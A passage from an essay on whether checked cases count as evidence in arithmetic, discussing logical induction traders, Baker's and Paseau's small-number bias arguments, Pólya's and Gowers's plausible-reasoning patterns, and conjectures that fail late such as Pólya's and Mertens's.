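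A trader who expects just one exception, at 3^^^3, is harder to drive out of the market. Suppose only two traders are active. One backs R and always bets on a regular label. The other backs E_(3^^^3), so it makes the same bets for the first 3^^^3 labels and the opposite bet on the next one. Until then both win at the same rate, so the ratio of their money stays constant. If the first has w dollars and the second has v when they disagree, and each stakes everything, their orders balance at a price of w/(w + v) for the regular label. Bayes' rule gives the regular label the same probability when the two hypotheses have prior weights in the ratio w to v.

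The starting weights therefore determine the result here, as they did for a Bayesian. With equal budgets, if R's backer is 25 places ahead of the other on the list, it has 2^25 times the weight, which is the defender's factor. If the two are next to each other, the factor is only 2, and the chance of an irregular label is 1/3. The criterion does not set the order of the list. In the 2018 comments under cousin_it's post, Kosoy wrote that logical induction more or less depends on a collection of traders and a "prior" over them, but that this is not a true prior because several traders may matter at once for understanding the same environment.

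In the full algorithm, many other traders affect the price, including some that bet on a range of simple exceptions. They can change the size of the disagreement, but they have no evidence that separates R from E_(3^^^3) either.

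## Whether a run of cases is evidence in arithmetic

Every method in the earlier sections assumes that checked cases count as evidence. Some philosophers have denied this for the natural numbers. If they are right, E_(3^^^3) is a minor worry, because a mathematician who has tested a law on a billion numbers has no more reason to believe it than before testing it.

### A sample of small numbers

The German logician Gottlob Frege questioned in 1884 whether a run of cases is evidence in arithmetic. When we generalize about the physical world, he wrote, we rely on one place or moment being as good as another, but position in the number series is "not a matter of indifference". For example, only even numbers split into two equal whole parts, 4 and 9 are squares, and 8 is a cube. *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau, 2021) discusses this passage as a forerunner of more recent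 scepticism about small numbers.

The philosopher Alan Baker turned the remark into an argument in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007). He called a number minute if people can write it in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents on exponents. Every case anyone can check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. A number's size also affects its other properties. Primes and squares become rarer as numbers grow, and no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, though many larger numbers do. The checked cases are therefore a biased sample, and Baker concluded that they should not raise anyone's confidence in a general law at all. 3^^^3 is not minute because it needs a tower of exponents, so the late exception from the LessWrong dispute falls outside any sample we could take.

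The philosophers Walsh and Waxman replied that physical samples are biased in much the same way as samples of small numbers. Everything we observe is close to us in space and time, yet we generalize from it to distant places. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, answers that closeness depends on the observer, whereas smallness belongs to the number itself, and we already know that smallness makes a difference. Paseau sympathizes with Walsh and Waxman's reply but doubts that it will move a sceptic, who can point to the sort of disanalogy Baker describes.

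Paseau finds the first 4 × 10^18 cases of Goldbach's conjecture less convincing than the same number of random angles that all satisfy a trigonometric identity. A better sample would not remove the bias. Nobody can draw a natural number at random with equal chances for all, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot sum to 1.

Bayes' rule supports only part of the 2007 argument. Suppose a proposed law has probability 0.4 of being true, 0.2 of having an exception among the numbers we can check, and 0.4 of having exceptions only further out. If we check all those numbers and find no exception, the law's probability rises to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The checks therefore have some weight, unless the reasoner gave the law probability 0 or was already sure that no small number would break it. So "no weight at all" is too strong, although the law and the distant exceptions are still equally probable.

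### Small numbers as hard cases

In 2024 Baker withdrew his argument. He still thinks the sample is biased, but now thinks the bias makes the sample better evidence. Suppose we test a claimed limit on human strength by measuring 1,000 professional athletes. They are not typical people, but if anyone can exceed the limit, they probably can.

He argues that the numbers up to 1,000 resemble the athletes, because important properties are concentrated there. By contrast, none of the 1,000 numbers between 500² and 501² is a square. Most properties also have their first instance among the small numbers, and general claims often fail at such boundaries. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, excludes 2, the smallest even number. Rare combinations of properties also appear early. The only Fibonacci numbers that are also squares are 0, 1 and 144.

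The argument works well against an exception that arises from a property that small numbers share. If a large number breaks a law because it is a square, a small square will probably break it too. The argument works less well against E_N, where the exceptional number need not have anything in common with smaller ones. Baker also grants that other evidence can override his view. For instance, larger numbers have more chances to be the sum of two cubes in three different ways, so it is unsurprising that the smallest such number is 87,539,319.

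Goldbach's conjecture has the opposite tendency. Paseau gives a rough argument that a typical even number near 2N is the sum of two primes in roughly N/(ln N)² ways. For the largest even numbers that computers have checked, this is about 10^15 ways. If the primes behave like a random set with the same density, the chance that such a number is not the sum of two primes is minute, and it shrinks as N grows.

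In this random model, the probability of an exception depends on a number's size and simple factors but not on its name, so an exception at 2 × 3^^^3 is far less likely than one just beyond the checked range. Under Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, exceptions are more likely at numbers with short names. A reasoner who trusts the random model therefore has a reason to dismiss the late exception without measuring the length of any sentence.

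Sometimes a proof rules out late exceptions instead. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. An early figure for "sufficiently large" was 3^(3^15), which has nearly seven million digits, so no computer could check all the cases below it. But only finitely many possible exceptions remained, and each successful check removed one. Harald Helfgott proved the remaining cases in 2013.

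### What Pólya's patterns measure

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya defended the use of examples in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). In one of his patterns, A implies B, B is very improbable in itself, and B turns out to be true, so A becomes much more credible. If B was quite probable anyway, A becomes only a little more credible. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, derives both patterns from Bayes' rule:

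P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A))

Suppose A implies B and has a probability of 50 percent. If B would have a 1 percent chance of being true if A were false, learning that B is true raises the probability of A to 99 percent. If that chance were 95 percent, the probability of A would rise only to about 51 percent.

The weight of a case therefore depends on what else the reasoner knows. Gowers considers the fact that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. A beginner who thinks large primes are scarce might find it impressive. Someone who knows how common large primes are would expect it whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, and so learns almost nothing about the conjecture from it.

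Corfield, in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, regards Pólya as a Bayesian who avoided numbers. Pólya held that everyone should revise a belief in the same direction but that experts may differ about how far. He did use numbers in a few cases, including Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. An icosahedron has 12 vertices, 30 edges and 20 faces, so it fits. Pólya reckoned that about 1 in 60 triples of numbers up to 30 would fit by chance, and concluded that the formula had become about 60 times as credible.

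Corfield finds two faults in this. First, the factor of 60 multiplies the odds of the formula against a chance fit, not its probability. A formula with a prior of 10 percent would rise to about 87 percent, whereas multiplying its probability by 60 would give an impossible 600 percent. Second, any such solid has at least one and a half times as many edges as faces, and at least one and a half times as many edges as vertices. This rules out many of Pólya's triples, so a rival to Euler's formula that took these limits into account would have made the fit less surprising.

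A few cases can be enough when chance is a poor explanation. Corfield's example is the link between the monster, a huge finite group of symmetries, and the j-function, which nineteenth-century mathematicians used to study elliptic curves. The group acts on spaces of 1, 196,883, 21,296,876 and 842,609,326 dimensions, among others. Three coefficients of the function are sums of these numbers:

- 196,884 = 196,883 + 1
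- 21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1
- 864,299,970 = 842,609,326 + 21,296,876 + 2 × 196,883 + 2 × 1

When John McKay noticed the first sum, others told him he was talking nonsense. After the next few, a connection was nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds later found the explanation. By contrast, 1.5 billion successful checks had not settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a function closely tied to the primes equals zero. Corfield adds that another 100 million checks of the same kind would hardly matter, but 100 million in a distant region would matter a little more.

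He also quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who wrote of mathematical conjectures, "Instances alone cannot sway us!" Rosenkrantz would nevertheless have staked $100 on the twin prime conjecture for a return of $10,000, because theoretical arguments predict how many twin primes there should be. The bet is a modest endorsement, since it requires only a little over 1 percent confidence, but it shows how background theory can give a law the positive prior it needs before instances can support it.

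Pólya's patterns explain why checking cases often works, but they leave the comparison between R and E_N to the prior.

### Reasons and miracles

Gowers proposes a source for that prior. He suggests that when mathematicians call a conjecture probably true, they are judging whether certain kinds of reason exist. His "no-miracle principle" is that any apparent miracle in mathematics happens for a reason. He uses "miracle" to mean, roughly, an event that is simple to describe but that we had good grounds to think very unlikely. A conjecture is probably true, then, if it could be false only through a miracle and nobody can imagine a reason for that miracle.

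He tests the idea on a late exception of his own, the claim that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes but every other even number above 2 is. All the computed cases of Goldbach's conjecture fit this claim too. But the claim is false if the primes are distributed as usual, since 2^1,000,000,000 should then be the sum of two primes in an enormous number of ways. Goldbach's conjecture is false only if the primes follow some unusual pattern that avoids an even number. The computations show no hint of such a pattern, so they support the original conjecture and not the altered one.

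This makes the prior of E_N depend on more than the length of N's name. An isolated exception at N would need some fact that singles out N, so the prior also depends on how likely such a fact is. For most laws, nobody knows of any fact that would single out 3^^^3.

Such reasons can still be hard to foresee. The number e^(π√163) begins 262,537,412,640,768,743.999999999999, and anyone who stopped there would probably conclude that it is a whole number. In fact the next two digits are 2 and 5. The j-function explains both the long run of nines and its end, because it gives

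e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − (about 196,884 / e^(π√163)).

The last term is about 7.5 × 10^−13, and its numerator is the coefficient that McKay recognized. Gowers says that a reader who did not know this theory would lose a bet against such a near miss, even though the bet would be reasonable.

### Testing naturalness on R and E_N

To apply the no-miracle principle, we need a way to tell a simple description from an artificial one. Gowers suggests that a mathematical statement is more natural the less it depends on fixed constants that have no connection with its subject. For example, if x² is the identity for every element x of a group, then the order of multiplication in the group does not matter. We can remove the 2 from this theorem by restating the condition as "every element is its own inverse". If we change the 2 to a 5, the statement has no such restatement, and it is also false.

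By this test, R is more natural than any E_N. R involves only odd numbers and the label, while E_N needs a number unrelated to either. Although 3^^^3 takes only five characters to write, it is still an unexplained constant. The test therefore favours R without counting symbols, which is what the defender in 2013 needed.

It does not quantify the difference, so "more natural" could mean twice as probable or a trillion times as probable. Gowers also remarks that his altered Goldbach conjecture is a little more natural because its constant has a concise expression. If so, 3^^^3 is a more natural place for an exception than a typical number of the same size, and some of the description-length problem returns.

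Steiner's puzzle raises a further problem, because people can attach a label to any numbers they like. No theorem explains why "odd" applies to 7, and whoever introduced the label could easily have left out 9. In Steiner's story the word turned out to mean "prime", which leaves out 9 and is as free of arbitrary constants as R. The test counts against E_4 but gives no reason to prefer "odd number" to "prime".

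Goodman's problem also remains for a label with no known meaning. In a language built on the starred label, E_(3^^^3) is the statement that needs no constant. Gowers admits that he has no account of a miracle that avoids this problem. The problem matters less for a stated law of arithmetic, because mathematicians already share the notions of addition, multiplication and primality, and would need 3^^^3 to define the starred label from them.

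What counts as natural also depends on what one knows. Gowers describes marking points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at one place inside. One to five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests doubling, but six points give 31. A mathematician could have ruled out doubling in advance, because n points never give more than n⁴ regions and repeated doubling eventually exceeds n⁴. The simplest polynomial through the first five values correctly gives 31 and then 57, so the apparent exception fits a better rule.

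### Patterns that failed late

In 1919 Pólya himself proposed a law that fails late. He found that for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He conjectured that this holds for every larger n. Baker recounts how the conjecture was disproved. In 1958 Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere below e^832, or about 10^361. Two years later Lehman found a failure at 906,180,359, and in 1980 Tanaka proved that the first one is at 906,150,257.

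Mertens's conjecture concerns a similar total, which counts only numbers not divisible by any square above 1. The total at n is the count of such numbers up to n with an even number of prime factors, minus the count with an odd number. At n = 10 it is 3 − 4 = −1. The conjecture was that the total's absolute value is below √n for every n above 1. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it sometimes exceeds 1.06 × √n, but their proof did not identify any n at which this happens.

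The third well-known case compares the number of primes up to x with the logarithmic integral, the area under the curve 1/ln t from 2 to x. Up to a million there are 78,498 primes, and the integral gives about 78,627. Apart from a few values below 10, the integral was too high wherever anyone had checked. Littlewood nevertheless proved in the 1910s that the number of primes overtakes the integral infinitely often. Nobody has found where this first happens, but according to Paseau it is no later than about 1.4 × 10^316.

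All three patterns fail for related reasons. Each total departs from its usual course by a sum of waves that repeat as the logarithm of x grows, one for each relevant zero of the Riemann zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the integral's overestimate has a steady part of about √x/ln x, and the ten largest waves together can cancel only about two thirds of it. The count of primes overtakes the integral only when more than twenty waves are close to their peaks at once, which happens very rarely.

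Mathematicians can therefore look for failures by calculating where the waves line up, without counting any primes. The logarithmic scale also makes a long run of checks less varied than it appears. Someone who checks every number up to 10^19 has covered only about 6 percent of the distance to 1.4 × 10^316 on that scale. The cases are far from independent, like the billion sentences about pi in *Logical Induction* that were all true because of one digit. Gowers reports that Odlyzko is agnostic about the Riemann hypothesis for a similar reason, even though Odlyzko has examined 175 million consecutive zeros in a very distant region. The zeta function reaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even this region may not be typical.

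These cases are a problem for the view that small numbers are the most severe test. Pólya's conjecture fails at 906,150,257 because a running total has drifted just far enough by then, not because that number has a rare property, and checking small numbers could not have revealed this. Baker rightly replies that evidence can support a law that turns out to be false, but that does not show that the first 1,500 cases were especially severe tests.

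A pattern can also fail for algebraic reasons. The numbers n² + 1 and (n+1)² + 1 have no common factor when n is 0 or 1. Any common factor must divide their difference, 2n + 1, and therefore also 4(n² + 1) − (2n+1)(2n−1), which is always 5. They share the factor 5 when n = 2, where they are 5 and 10, and at every fifth n after that. The same kind of calculation for n^17 + 9 and (n+1)^17 + 9 gives a 52-digit prime in place of the 5. The first n at which these two have a common factor is about 8.4 × 10^51, which is too large to find by trying cases in order but can be calculated with algebra.

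Smooth structures on ordinary space, the example in Steiner's 2013 comment, come closest to E_N. Mathematicians had settled every other dimension by the 1960s, and work by Michael Freedman and Simon Donaldson in the early 1980s showed that four is different. One reason involves the two-dimensional discs that topologists use to simplify shapes. A small push stops such a disc from crossing itself in five or more dimensions, but in four, which is 2 + 2, it can cross itself at isolated points that no small push removes. In Gowers's terms, the 4 is not an arbitrary constant, though nobody could have known that from the first three cases.

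### What happens after the first failure

| Pattern | First failure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,257 | fails infinitely often |
| Mertens's conjecture | unknown | fails infinitely often |
| Fewer primes than the logarithmic integral (above 10) | unknown, at most about 1.4 × 10^316 | fails infinitely often |
| n^17 + 9 and (n+1)^17 + 9 share no factor | about 8.4 × 10^51 | fails once in every 8.9 × 10^51 numbers |
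| One smooth structure on n-dimensional space | 4 | holds in every later dimension |

Only the last pattern has a single exception, at the fourth case, and then holds for good. Other familiar single exceptions are early too. The numbers 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers above 1, as Preda Mihăilescu proved in 2002, and 2 is the only even prime. The late failures in the table recur because the waves or remainders that cause them recur. They therefore support some caution about long runs, but none is an example of an E_N with a large N.

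The exceptions also don't fall at numbers with short descriptions, like 10^100 or 3^^^3. For example, 906,150,257 has no obvious short description except "the first failure of Pólya's conjecture", which only restates the law.

In 2007 Baker had one candidate for a law that holds for every minute number and fails later, the comparison of primes with the logarithmic integral. He relied on a very large bound for the first failure, but D'Alessandro pointed out that the much smaller bound near 10^316 rules the candidate out, because that number is minute. Yet simple rules can produce such late failures. For example, 6 is 2² + 2, and replacing each 2 by 3 and then subtracting 1 gives 3³ + 3 − 1 = 29. In turn, 29 is 3³ + 2, and replacing each 3 by 4 and then subtracting 1 gives 257. The next two terms are 3,125 and 46,655. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of this kind eventually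 falls to 0, but this one takes more than 3^^^3 steps. "The next term is above 0" is therefore a pattern that holds more than 3^^^3 times and then fails, though it does not resume after the failure.

A list like this cannot show how often patterns fail late. Mathematicians remember Pólya's conjecture because its failure was surprising, but they soon forget a claim like "every odd number is prime or a square", which holds up to 13 and fails at 15. Laws that hold without exception also attract little comment. The example with n^17 + 9 is even more selective, since anyone can try different exponents and constants until the first failure is impressively large. Paseau notes that for any N it is very easy to invent a conjecture that first fails there.

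A fairer sample would consist of guesses that people recorded before they knew the answers. Gowers's nearest example is the use of Neil Sloane's database of integer sequences. A mathematician calculates the first few terms of a new sequence, finds one in the database that starts the same way, and guesses that the two agree forever. Gowers reports that the guess is often right but gives no success rate.
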